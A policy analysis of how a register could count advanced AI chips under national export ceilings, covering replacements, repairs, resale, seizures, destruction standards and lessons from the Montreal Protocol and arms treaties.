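The bill is still before Congress. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Supporters now want to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) listed location trackers among the measures lawmakers were still considering. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass as high as 65%.

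Press summaries can make the bill seem stricter than it is. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes it as requiring chipmakers to track the location of advanced processors. The June text leaves the choice of method to the Commerce Department, which could accept any of the following:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic confirmation by a US-based or other trusted company that all its chips are accounted for
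- timing checks using a trusted server
- another method that gives "significant confidence" that the chips have not gone to a prohibited destination

The department could therefore implement the bill without any location checks. Requirements could also vary by region and company, so a US cloud provider might have to submit a signed statement while a new Malaysian company might have to run the software.

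The June version weakens a reporting requirement that matters for a register. Under the committee's March text, the final regulation had to require reports to BIS whenever a security method failed to confirm that a chip was still where it should be, but under the June version it "may" require them. If it doesn't, a company could discover that 40 chips had stopped responding and have no duty under this bill to tell anyone.

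Under the June text, the department would have 210 days after enactment to report to Congress on suitable methods, 270 days to propose regulations and a year to finish them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the requirements would be due by December 2027. The department could waive the requirements if it found that they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and met other conditions.

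The Congressional Budget Office expects the committee's version to require ten more full-time staff at BIS and cost $12 million from 2026 to 2031. Those staff would write regulations, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The office doesn't list running a register among their tasks, so keeping a full record of chips and their movements would probably cost more.

### Malaysia's planned disclosure law

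Malaysia, which imports AI chips, plans to make data centres disclose how many they import and how much electricity they use. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the requirement on 12 November 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). He also wants to know who operates each data centre and which large cloud companies use it. Malaysia has approved 117 data centre projects, of which 55 have begun operating, so the government could ask the other 62 for records from their first delivery.

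Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) describes the law as still under consideration. The government expects to put its data centre bill before Parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). Johari has since narrowed the planned disclosure to chips that are subject to US export controls. A Malaysian register limited to those chips would probably omit Chinese-made chips, but a cap on the country's total computing power would need to count them.

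A register also needs to record exports. Johari said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and then re-exported them. If the law covered only imports, those chips would stay on the register after they had left Malaysia. Malaysia has had additional requirements for exporting American AI chips since July 2025, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026), so it may be able to match imports against lawful exports. Chips that appear in neither the export records nor a data centre would then need an explanation.

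The same approach could work between countries. Exports of advanced chips to Malaysia now need a US licence, with an exception for certain US-related parties, according to Holland & Knight. If both governments shared serial numbers, they could use American shipping records to see which chips left and Malaysian disclosures to see which arrived. But Johari has not specified whether companies would have to give serial numbers or even chip models. Without these details, the two governments could compare totals but would have trouble identifying the chips that account for a discrepancy.

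When chips sit in rented space, it is unclear who should report, because the company that runs the building may own none of the chips inside it and may not know who uses them. The simplest solution would be to require the chips' owner to report each event and the building's operator to confirm arrivals and departures. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told the Malaysian press that most operators also have confidentiality agreements with their customers, and he recommended a secure, confidential way to report. When Johari answered questions in late November, the ministry did not yet have details of operators' customers based in China.

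Electricity figures can help check a declared number of chips but can't replace a count. Seven megawatts can run 10,000 SXM H100s or 20,000 PCIe H100s at full power, before allowing for cooling and other equipment. Idle chips use much less. If a company had declared 10,000 SXM chips and its site drew only 1 megawatt, most of them would have to be idle, switched off or somewhere else. Officials would know to visit that site first, but they would still have to look for the chips.

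## Chips that are returned, repaired, replaced or recovered

Officials can record in a register that a chip has failed or gone back to its maker, but they still have to decide whether the owner may import another. The number of chips this decision affects depends on how often owners replace them, which most published failure rates don't measure.

### Failures and dead chips

Operators of large clusters mostly count interruptions, the events that stop a training run. According to Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 model listed 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 H100s. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in a Meta training job on about 32,000 GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip Nvidia makes). Its breakdown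 attributes 214 of 678 interruptions to the GPU or its memory. With eight GPUs to a server, that is about three GPU interruptions a year for every 100 chips. But the rate varies with the cluster. The paper's figure for 100,000 GPUs, one failure of any kind every 18 minutes, implies nearly three times as many failures per chip as in the smaller job.

Most interruptions don't permanently disable a chip. Lablup, which makes software for managing AI clusters, recorded 17 failure events in 55 days on 504 B200s. Ten were faults that the GPU driver logged. Nvidia's standard remedy was to reset the GPU for six of them, reboot the server for two and restart the application for the other two. One faulty server can also cause many interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 of theirs to seven servers.

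In *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern on Delta, a University of Illinois supercomputer with 1,168 GPUs. Engineers could clear many serious errors with a reset or a reboot. They replaced GPUs that repeatedly failed to swap a damaged row of memory for a spare one.

The closest figure to a repair rate is from IBM, which reported hardware failures of 2–5% a month, many of which the supplier had to repair, according to *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware faults. That would be 24–60% a year, but it covers all hardware, not only AI chips. Meta tracks a "hardware-swap rate" separately from its training failures, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026). A swap rate for chips alone would be much more useful for setting a ceiling, but operators seem to rarely publish one.

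Inspectors also need to distinguish faulty chips from idle ones. *InfiniteHBD* (2025) found that 3.83% of the eight-GPU servers in a 2,880-GPU cluster were faulty at any given time, and calculated that this meant about 0.49% of the GPUs were faulty. Roughly 14 faulty chips were therefore keeping about 110 out of service, so an owner who reported all 110 as failed would overstate the number of failures about eightfold.

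### Why one-for-one replacement is not enough

Suppose a country has 1,000 working chips, 9% of them fail for good each year (an assumed rate), and the maker replaces every one. After four years, the maker has shipped 360 replacements. The gross count of chips shipped is 1,360, although the country has only 1,000 working chips at a time.

If the owners never return half of the 360 faulty units, and a local workshop repairs half of those 180, the country has 1,090 working chips. Whether officials notice the extra 90 depends on when they subtract faulty units from the count.

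| When officials subtract a faulty unit | Count after four years | Compared with 1,090 working chips |
|---|---|---|
| Never (gross count) | 1,360 | 270 too high |
| When the owner reports the fault | 1,000 | 90 too low |
| When the maker receives the unit | 1,180 | 90 too high |

All 360 replacements in this example are one-for-one, since each matches a chip that failed. There are still 90 extra chips because nobody required the owners to give up the old units. A replacement rule therefore has to require proof that the old chip was returned or destroyed.

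The count of 1,180 is too high because it includes 90 broken chips that the owners kept and nobody repaired. Owners can correct the count by returning those chips. If the ceiling is 1,000, the same rule also stops the surplus from building up. In the first year, 90 chips fail and the owners return 45, so they may import only 45 replacements. Even if a workshop repairs 22 of the 45 chips they kept, the country has only 977 working chips.

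Ninety chips would not matter much to most governments, but at the same rates, a country that had filled its 2025 US allocation of 49,898 H100s would have had about 4,500 uncounted chips after four years.

### Entries for returns and repairs

The table gives the entry that seems to fit each kind of ceiling best.

| Event | Gross count | Net count | Chips in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller sends back unsold stock | No change | −1 when the maker receives it | −1 when the maker receives it |
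| Maker repairs a chip abroad and returns it | No second entry | −1 while abroad, allowance reserved | −1 while abroad, allowance reserved |
| Maker sends a replacement | +1 | +1, then −1 if the old chip leaves | +1, then −1 if the old chip leaves or its owner proves its destruction |
| Workshop repairs a chip locally | No change | No change | No change |
| Owner regains a lost chip | No change | No change | +1 if officials had accepted the loss |

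With a ratio, officials have to apply the same entries to both countries.

**Unsold stock.** If a distributor imports 1,000 chips, sells 800 and sends 200 back, a net count falls to 800. An export record from the country and a receipt from the maker, both listing serial numbers, can document the return. Proving that nobody used the chips in the meantime is harder. A distributor could rent them out for six months and return them as "unsold", which is one reason not to restore the allowance under a gross count. Suppliers can avoid the problem by shipping only against firm orders. Under a ratio, returns to sellers in the reference country deserve more scrutiny, because a sham sale there could raise the limit even if the chips are later returned.

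**Repair abroad.** A gross count should include a chip only once if it goes abroad for repair and comes back. Under the other counts, the chip leaves the total while it is away, but officials should reserve its place under the cap. Otherwise, if a country at its cap sent 50 chips for repair and imported 50 new ones as replacements, it would be 50 over when the repaired chips returned. The reservation should have an expiry date, but officials should extend it if the repairer confirms that it still has the chip, because the owner often can't control the delay. *SIGMA* (2025) found that repair times in a cluster of up to 2,144 accelerators depended mainly on the outside supplier's servicing schedule.

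A serial number that matches before and after repair is good evidence that the same chip came back, but the repairer may have fitted a new processor to the old board, leaving the printed label unchanged. Checking the chip's identity key would reveal the substitution. The new processor should get its own entry, and the old one should stay in the count until the repairer provides proof of scrapping it.

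Owners have a strong reason to want a replacement before they return a faulty chip, because one faulty chip can take a whole server out of use. The owner then holds two chips instead of one for some weeks. With 90 failures a year and 60 days to send each unit back, about 15 faulty chips would be awaiting return at any time. Officials could allow a margin of 20 for every 1,000 chips. An owner who returned nothing would use up that margin in less than three months, and would then have to return an old chip before getting another new one. This limits the surplus to 20 chips, even if a workshop repairs every faulty chip the owner kept.

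Owners can also keep spares on site, and these should count from the day they arrive. Lablup's cluster kept three of its 63 servers (24 of its 504 chips) in reserve. For a larger system, Cui and colleagues estimated that operators would need 5–20% more GPUs to cover failures. A cap on chips in place that ignored spares would therefore miss a good deal of usable hardware.

A chip repaired locally never leaves the country, so its status in the register only needs to change to "under repair" and back. The owner and the workshop should both report the repair by serial number, and the chip should pass an identity check once it is running. Officials should not subtract a chip from the total merely because its owner calls it beyond repair, since another workshop may be able to fix it.

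### How US rules treat servicing and replacement

The main US rule is licence exception RPL, in 15 CFR 740.10, which lets exporters supply replacements and send back repaired goods without applying for a new licence. The government's online text, eCFR's *License Exception Servicing and replacement of parts and equipment (RPL)*, sets several limits as of August 2026:

- The original item must have reached its destination lawfully.
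- A replacement must not perform better than the original. An H200 could not replace an H100, for instance, because it has more memory.
- Someone must destroy the old item abroad or return it, either before the replacement ships or "promptly" afterwards. The rule does not set a number of days.
- Exporters may not build up a stock of spares abroad, though they may refill a stock of spare parts that BIS has already authorised.
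- Countries that the US government designates as supporters of terrorism are excluded.

As of July 2026, eCFR's *Restrictions on all License Exceptions* included RPL among the few exceptions that exporters could use to send advanced AI chips to China or to companies with a Chinese parent. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed two other exceptions, so RPL is probably still available.

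The conditions differ for parts and complete pieces of equipment. The provision on parts covers "defective or worn" ones, while the provision on equipment excludes anything worn out from normal use. On a plain reading, an exporter could replace a worn-out H100 module as part of a server but could not replace a whole server because it had worn out. For some destinations that BIS groups together on national security grounds, the exporter must also replace faulty equipment within 12 months or the warranty period, whichever is shorter. China is in that group but is exempt from the time limit.

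These rules were not written for ceilings, and they fit the recent US ones awkwardly. The 2025 country total counted licensed TPP, so replacements under RPL would apparently not have used any of the allocation. For sales to China under the 2026 rule, BIS applies the 50% test when it reviews a licence application. A replacement that needs no licence would apparently avoid both that test and the laboratory check. But it would still be an export, so a literal count would include it and leave less room for the exporter's next application. BIS could prevent this for parts by requiring a licence for replacements as a condition of the original licence, which RPL expressly allows.

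RPL's requirement to return or destroy the old unit is right for a ceiling, but its recordkeeping rules for AI chips are weak. Exporters of explosives detectors and certain military items must keep a certificate that the old item was destroyed or returned, along with its location and the recipient's name, but RPL does not require this for AI chips. Requiring the same records for AI chips, with serial numbers added, would give BIS most of what it needs to count replacements correctly.

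### The repair trade in China

RPL does not cover smuggled chips, because their original export was unlawful. Nvidia therefore cannot legally repair or replace restricted chips that reached China without authorisation, and independent workshops repair them instead. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, reported about a dozen such firms, mostly working on H100s and the older A100s. Two of the firms, both in Shenzhen, gave that estimate. One said it repaired up to 500 AI chips a month, and the other up to 200. The larger firm tests repaired chips in a room for 256 servers, under conditions like those of a customer's data centre.

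The workshops diagnose faults in circuit boards and memory, repair fans and replace broken parts. The larger firm charges 10,000–20,000 yuan ($1,400–2,800) per chip. A new server with eight H20s costs more than 1 million yuan, or over 125,000 yuan per chip. A repair costs at most 16% as much as a new H20, and the repaired chip is much better for training than an H20. An Nvidia spokesperson called using restricted products without official support "a nonstarter, both technically and economically". Nvidia has a commercial interest in that claim, and the workshops' customers evidently find the repairs worthwhile.

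At full capacity the two firms could carry out 8,400 repairs a year. People in the industry told Reuters that a GPU generally runs for two to five years before it needs repair, so they alone could maintain a stock of roughly 17,000 to 42,000 chips. This range estimates the firms' capacity, not the number of smuggled chips, since they may not be fully booked and the same chip may come back twice. Still, with that much capacity, the 90 repaired chips in the earlier example are plausible. Officials shouldn't assume that a faulty H100 is permanently out of use just because its maker won't service it.

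H200s that reach China under the January 2026 rule, by contrast, can qualify for RPL because they were exported lawfully, so their owners have less need of an independent workshop. If Nvidia replaces faulty units and requires their return, it also keeps them out of the repair trade.

### Chips that BIS lets operators keep in service

Some chips outside China also lack a clear licence history. BIS had stopped enforcing the 2025 framework, but its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that BIS still enforced the 2023 licence requirement for companies based in China or with a parent there, wherever their data centres are. The guidance adds that "bona fide operators" of data centres need not stop using, storing, servicing or disposing of their chips because of it, "until further notice".

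In *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), Hogan Lovells interprets BIS's enforcement guidance as covering data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) confirmed in June that the guidance also applies to servers containing the chips. However, as Holland & Knight (2026) pointed out, it does not define a bona fide operator.

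The guidance lets an operator repair a chip, but it does not authorise anyone to export a replacement. RPL would not authorise one either if the original shipment was unlawful. Owners of these chips therefore have good reason to repair them locally and keep them running as long as possible. The guidance also does not require operators to report what they repair or throw away. A count based on licences would miss the chips while they were working and when they were scrapped. A count of chips in place should include them, whether or not their owners did anything wrong.

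### Chips regained after theft, default or a false report

When police recover a stolen chip, its original entry should be reactivated, with a new line recording the recovery. If the chip were given a new entry instead, it would be counted as two shipments in a gross count. The new entry would also be separated from the chip's history, including the record of any replacement the owner had already received.

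Suppose a country is at its ceiling of 10,000 chips in place when thieves take 100. Officials subtract the stolen chips from the count, and the owner imports 100 replacements. If police then find the stolen chips in the same country, the count rises to 10,100. Ordering the owner to destroy 100 working chips would punish it for reporting the recovery, and other owners might then not report theirs. It would be better to let the owner keep the chips and reduce its next imports by 100. The problem doesn't arise if officials never subtract losses from the count.

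If a report of loss proves false or mistaken, for example because inspectors find the chips still running, the correction should apply from the date of the original report so that the register shows how long the owner was over the limit.

When a borrower defaults, the lender may take possession of chips pledged as security. The country's total changes only if the chips leave the country. Under company ceilings, however, the chips move from the borrower's balance to the lender's, and the lender may be a bank with no allowance for AI chips. The bank could store them under a separate status until it finds an authorised buyer, and they would still count toward the country's ceiling. A court order or repossession agreement would support the record of the transfer if it listed the chips' serial numbers.

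### Seized chips

BIS can stop a shipment at any stage and order its return or unloading at any port, under the same regulation that keeps RPL available for AI chips. That provision doesn't specify what happens to the chips afterwards. An agency might hold them as evidence, return them to the exporter, sell them or destroy them. After a seizure, a register should therefore list the agency as the holder and record the final outcome separately.

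How seized chips count toward a ceiling depends on where they are seized. In the earlier case of 1,000 chips sent from Singapore to Malaysia, 40 went missing on the way. If customs officers in a third country seize 30 of them, officials can take those 30 off Singapore's total and release the allowance reserved for them in Malaysia. The other ten remain unresolved. If Malaysian officers instead seize the 30 in Malaysia, the chips have arrived and should count there. The Malaysian government could later use them or auction them to a local data centre, so they should stay in Malaysia's total until they leave the country or, under a count of chips in place, until someone proves they were destroyed.

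Smugglers may have removed the labels from a seized chip, and a broken chip cannot complete an identity check. A chip that officials cannot identify needs a provisional entry with a photograph, the place of seizure and any surviving markings. If the maker later identifies the chip, officials can merge the provisional entry with the original. If the chip entered the country before the register began, it will have no original entry, and the provisional entry becomes its first.

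## Chips that are resold, moved on, repurposed or scrapped

Many chips still work when their first owner no longer wants them. The owner may sell them, ship them to another site, return them to a leasing company, strip them for parts or destroy them. Only the events that reduce the computing power in the country should make room under the cap for new imports.

### The second-hand market

Nobody seems to publish a count of the used AI chips that change hands each year. There is more evidence on prices, although most of it comes from companies with a stake in the trade.

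Barkr's *GPU Resale vs Rental* (2026) put a used H100 at $25,000–30,000 in April 2026, and an A100, from the previous generation, at $10,000–15,000. Barkr, which sells valuations to lenders who accept chips as collateral, estimates that chips lose 30–40% of their list price in the first year and then hold their value for two to four years. Figures from Silicon Data, which tracks chip prices, don't fit that pattern. According to the Russian report *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже* (2026), Silicon Data put the B200 at 158% of its launch price in September 2026, about a year after launch, while the H100 had kept more than half its original price and the A100 a quarter.

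One large lot suggests much lower prices for old chips. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes 300 racks with 9,600 decommissioned A100s, offered for $59.7 million. It valued the A100s at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each, a quarter of Barkr's lowest figure. These were the 40-gigabyte version, which may explain part of the gap. Mint's *IT hardware reseller lists GPUs from decommissioned Nvidia supercomputer on eBay* reports that the listing ended without a confirmed sale, so the asking price is weak evidence too. But the lot shows how large a single resale can be. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992, so the 9,600 chips add up to 47.9 million TPP, equivalent to about 3,027 H100s or 6% of a country's 2025 US allocation.

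The volume of trade is much less certain. Compute Exchange opened a marketplace for used H100s and A100s in July 2026 and reported requests (not completed sales) for anything from hundreds to tens of thousands of chips, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). The company's chief executive also founded Silicon Data, so she has an interest in both the trade and the price figures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the world's cumulative AI computing capacity above 15 million H100 equivalents. If owners resold an assumed 5% of that in a year, the resales would total 750,000 H100 equivalents, fifteen times one country's 2025 allocation.

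*AI Chip Lifespans*, from Princeton CITP, a university technology policy centre, doubts that the market can absorb many old chips at good prices. It notes that Nvidia's data centre business takes in more than $115 billion a year, far more than the likely buyers of used chips could spend, and that H100 rents had fallen from over $8 an hour to $2.10 by December 2025. The rental evidence is now out of date. H100 rents rose 35% during 2026, and even A100s cost more to rent than in January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. The doubt about volume remains, because nobody has shown how many used chips the market can absorb.

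Buyers of resold chips include start-ups, cloud providers, universities and ordinary companies. As Princeton CITP notes, they need power, cooling and expertise to run the chips, which should make most of them fairly easy for officials to identify. Barkr's early sales data suggest that eight-chip servers sell about four times faster than single PCIe cards. The single cards are probably harder to trace because they fit into many ordinary servers.

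Estimates of a chip's life vary because they measure different things. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs, starting with Nvidia's V100, and found a median of 3.9 years between a design's release and its last known use in training one of the ten largest models of the day. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have spread the cost of their chips over six years in their accounts, though Amazon has since cut this to five for some servers. The investor Michael Burry called such stretching of schedules "one of the most common frauds in the modern era", according to Fortune (2025). Chips can keep working for longer than either figure. Microsoft rented out V100s for about seven and a half years before retiring them in September 2025, according to Barkr. With a similar life, a chip imported in 2026 would still be running in 2033, so officials shouldn't drop chips from the count just because their owners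 have written them off.

### Sales that leave the chips in the country

A sale between two firms in the same country only moves chips from the seller's balance to the buyer's. Matching reports from both firms, with serial numbers, should be enough proof, though ideally an identity check at the buyer's site would back them up. If each company has its own cap, the buyer needs enough room under its cap before delivery. Officials should treat firms with the same parent as one, as under the 2025 exception for small buyers.

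A sale and leaseback is harder to classify. If a company at its ceiling of 5,000 chips sells 2,000 to a finance company, leases them back and buys 2,000 new ones, it still owns 5,000 chips but runs 7,000. Such deals can be ordinary finance. Barkr mentions a financing vehicle, reportedly with $2 billion from Nvidia, that buys chips and leases them to xAI. The ceiling would hold if leased chips counted against the company that runs them.

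Under that rule, when a lease ends, the chips move from the old operator's balance to that of the leasing company or the next operator. The national total changes only if the leasing company takes the chips abroad. A return note listing serial numbers can document the handover, provided someone checks the list against the chips in the racks.

An insolvency works the same way, except that the seller may be a liquidator who has never handled an export licence and must raise money quickly. Barkr finds that a server in a data centre with a secure power supply is worth more than the same server in a warehouse, so buyers will often want to leave the chips where they are. It also warns lenders that export controls have removed China as a lawful buyer, which lowers the price in a forced sale. The liquidator may therefore be tempted by a better offer from a buyer who asks for no paperwork. Officials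 could require a list of serial numbers as soon as insolvency proceedings open, and could clear likely buyers in advance. They may also be able to use the lender's records, since some loan agreements require live data showing that the chips are running.

Like the 2025 allocations, the January 2026 rule can block a sale within a country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a presumption of denial for transfers within China, so a Chinese firm that lawfully imported H200s would probably not get permission to sell its surplus to another Chinese firm. The rule keeps chips with buyers that BIS has reviewed, but it also gives owners of surplus chips a reason to sell them secretly.

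### Sales and moves abroad

Under two-sided entry, a chip sold abroad leaves the exporting country's balance only when the importing country confirms its arrival.

An export declaration alone is poor evidence because diversion is so profitable. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that in November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, five to six times the US price. At $3.4 million, a smuggler could make at least $2.7 million per server before other costs. There is also an incentive to divert old chips. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that A100 servers there had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. An owner who declares a shipment to Thailand but sends it to China would collect both the high price and the right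 to import replacements.

Officials could make the credit provisional for, say, 90 days, and confirm it only if the chips then pass an identity and location check in the declared country. Chips that disappear after arrival would be the importing country's responsibility, but the exporting country's officials would know not to approve that buyer again.

For American chips, BIS will often have its own record. Holland & Knight explain that advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Brazil or the United Arab Emirates have needed a licence since November 2026, with some exceptions. According to National Law Review, when a sale doesn't need a licence, the seller must warn the buyer that certain later changes in use will need BIS's permission. This duty covers re-exports and transfers as well as exports, so it should apply to second-hand dealers.

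Two-sided entry offers less protection when a company ships chips to its own data centre in another country, because the same company reports the departure and the arrival. Customs or an independent operator of the receiving site should confirm the transfer, and there should also be a location check.

The company might also bring the chips back. Suppose a country is at its ceiling of 10,000 chips when a company moves 500 abroad, and local buyers import 500 new ones in their place. If the first 500 then return, the country has 10,500. Officials can prevent this by treating a returning chip like any other import, so that it has to wait until there is room under the ceiling.

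### The Montreal Protocol and used goods

The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is the closest precedent for national ceilings with credits. It defines a country's annual consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports

and weights each chemical by the damage it does, much as TPP weights each chip by its speed. A country can subtract chemicals that it destroys by an approved method, and chemicals that factories use up in making other substances. In 1992 the parties decided to leave imports and exports of recycled and used chemicals out of the formula, though governments still had to report them.

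The Montreal Protocol's export rule suits chips well. Since 1993, countries in the treaty have not been able to subtract exports to countries outside it when calculating their consumption of ozone-depleting substances. A chip ceiling could likewise give credit only for exports to countries that keep a count of their own. Otherwise owners could send chips to a country without a ceiling and import new ones to replace them, and the total across both countries would have no limit.

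The exemption for used goods is a poor fit for chips. It makes sense for chemicals because the treaty protects a shared atmosphere. A recycled kilogram was already counted when it was produced, and moving it to another country does not add to the world's total. A chip ceiling, however, limits how much computing power one country holds, and a used H100 adds as much as a new one until it fails. Under the exemption, a country at its ceiling of 10,000 chips could import 5,000 used ones and hold 15,000. The exemption would be defensible only under a worldwide cap that did not depend on where the chips were.

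It also invited fraud. Industrialised countries had ended most production and imports of new CFCs, a group of refrigerants, by 1996. Factories in Russia, China and India were still making them, and millions of older air conditioners and refrigerators still needed them. Traders passed off new CFCs as recycled because recycled CFCs could still be imported legally. Laboratories had trouble telling new CFCs from well-cleaned used ones, and a trader could add a little oil to make a new batch look used. Estimates of the total illegal trade in the mid-1990s, including plain smuggling, are 10,000–20,000 tonnes a year.

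Governments responded by tracing where the used chemicals came from. A 1997 amendment to the treaty required each party to license imports and exports of all these chemicals, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. The US Environmental Protection Agency made importers of used CFCs apply before each shipment, naming the site the chemical came from and describing the equipment that had held it, so officials could check with the previous owner. The European Union later required containers of reclaimed HCFCs, a related group of refrigerants, to carry a batch number and the address of the plant that had cleaned the chemical. Donor countries also paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000. The closures probably did more than any label, since they cut off a major source of new CFCs.

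The same fraud would be easy with chips if used ones were exempt, because "used" has no clear technical meaning. A dealer could run new chips for a week and sell them as second-hand. Some nearly new chips already reach the second-hand market honestly. Barkr reports that Blackwell chips arrived there in early 2026, mainly from cancelled orders and short leases. Unlike their predecessors, officials could use serial numbers to check when a chip was made and who first bought it. But even a well-enforced exemption would let in real computing power. It is simpler to count every imported chip in full, new or used, and to ask importers of used ones for the serial numbers and the last holder.

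### Chips moved to other servers or taken apart

When a chip moves to another server, the only change in the register is which server it is linked to, and an identity check can confirm the new link once the chip is running. The owner should not get credit for switching a chip from training to answering users' questions either, because they can switch it back in an afternoon.

Taking a chip apart is more complicated. In an H100, the processor and its memory share one package, which the maker solders onto a circuit board. If the board fails, a skilled workshop can remove the package and solder it to another board. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found independent repair shops in China that salvage silicon from the dead boards of banned chips, but it doesn't give numbers that would show how common this is.

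Suppose an owner reports 100 dead modules as scrap. In 60, only the board has failed, and in the other 40, only the processor has failed. A workshop can move 40 of the good processors onto the 40 good boards. If officials gave credit for all 100 modules, the country would have 40 uncounted working chips and another 20 good processors without boards.

The register entry should therefore follow the processor. When a workshop moves a processor to another board, it should report the new board's serial number, and the total stays the same.

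If the ceiling is set partly in terms of memory or bandwidth, memory removed from chips matters too. Thousands of tiny connections bond each memory stack to the base of an H100's package, and there seems to be no public evidence of a trade in stacks removed from H100s. Gaming cards are easier to alter because their memory chips sit separately on the board.

Telepolis' *Chiny poległy. Tamtejsze firmy nadal wolą zachodni sprzęt*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Chinese buyers have been turning to gaming and workstation cards, which people there rebuild to run AI models. The price of one workstation card, the RTX 6000 Pro, rose from about 50,000 to 130,000 yuan within months. A card imported as gaming equipment may never have counted toward a ceiling on data centre chips, so rebuilding it adds AI capacity without any recorded import. If the rebuilt card meets the ceiling's definition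 of an AI chip, it should get a new entry when it is rebuilt. But officials would rarely learn of the rebuild unless the workshop reported it or an inspector found the card.

### What counts as destruction

An owner has little reason to destroy a working H100 that would sell for $25,000. If a company claims to have scrapped 1,000 of them, officials should ask why it gave up $25 million. The claim is more plausible for chips that have failed or for models that nobody wants to buy.

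Arms control treaties describe elimination in physical detail. Under the 1991 START treaty, a state that eliminated a heavy bomber had to cut off the tail at a place that was obviously not an assembly joint, separate the wings, and cut the rest of the fuselage in two. It then left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that the other side's satellites could see them. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to convert the chemicals in "an essentially irreversible way", with international inspectors present. Some treaties let states keep valuable parts. Before destroying a missile under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union could remove its nuclear warhead device and guidance equipment. That was reasonable for a missile treaty, but a chip rule with the same exception would let owners shred the board and keep the processor.

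Ordinary disposal certificates are mainly meant to show that data is gone and that a recycler has handled toxic waste properly. A good certificate lists the serial number, method, date and responsible person, which is useful for a register. But an AI chip's memory loses its contents when the power goes off, so a recycler can truthfully certify that a chip holds no data and then sell it. R2, a widely used recycling standard, ranks reuse above breaking equipment down for materials. This is sensible environmental policy, but a recycling certificate alone should therefore not earn credit.

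A chip can reasonably be treated as irreversibly destroyed if a skilled workshop could not restore it for less than the price of a replacement. Meeting this test requires breaking the silicon itself, because a processor can be moved to another board if only its connectors are cut or its board is snapped.

Shredding standards for data storage give a rough guide to how small the pieces should be. The German standard DIN 66399 limits fragments of electronic media to 160 square millimetres at one security level and 30 at the next. The H100's processor measures 814 square millimetres, so even the coarser shredding would break it into at least six pieces. A memory stack measures about 110–120 square millimetres, so it could stay intact under the 160 limit but would be broken under the 30 limit.

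Nobody can verify the destruction of chips by satellite, so the procedure has to put more weight on identity and witnesses:

1. The chip passes an identity check if it still runs. If not, the maker or an inspector examines the package and its markings.
2. An independent witness watches the shredding.
3. The recycler keeps the fragments until officials accept the report.
4. The register closes the entry.

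The first step matters most because, without it, an owner could put an H100's label on a worthless card and shred that instead. Only the processor package has to be shredded, so owners could still recover some money by selling the rest of the server.

### Credit for slowing a chip down

An owner might offer to slow its chips down instead of destroying them. Suppose a country has reached its ceiling of 10,000 H100s, and a firmware update cuts each one's TPP from 15,832 to 4,000. If officials gave credit for the difference, the country could import 7,473 more H100s. If someone then reversed the update, the country would have 17,473 H100s running at full speed.

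Experience suggests that somebody would remove a limiter from an AI chip. In 2021 Nvidia sold gaming cards with a limiter that roughly halved their speed at mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia soon removed the limit by mistake in a test driver, and by 2022 outside programmers had a tool that removed it completely. An AI chip's limiter might be better protected, but a government trying to remove it would also have more money and patience than cryptocurrency miners.

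Reversible changes have also caused disputes between states. Under the New START treaty, the United States altered some submarine launch tubes and bombers so they would no longer count as nuclear-armed. In 2018 Russia said it could not confirm the changes to 56 tubes and 41 bombers. The United States said it had followed the treaty, but Russia repeated the complaint when it suspended its participation in 2023.

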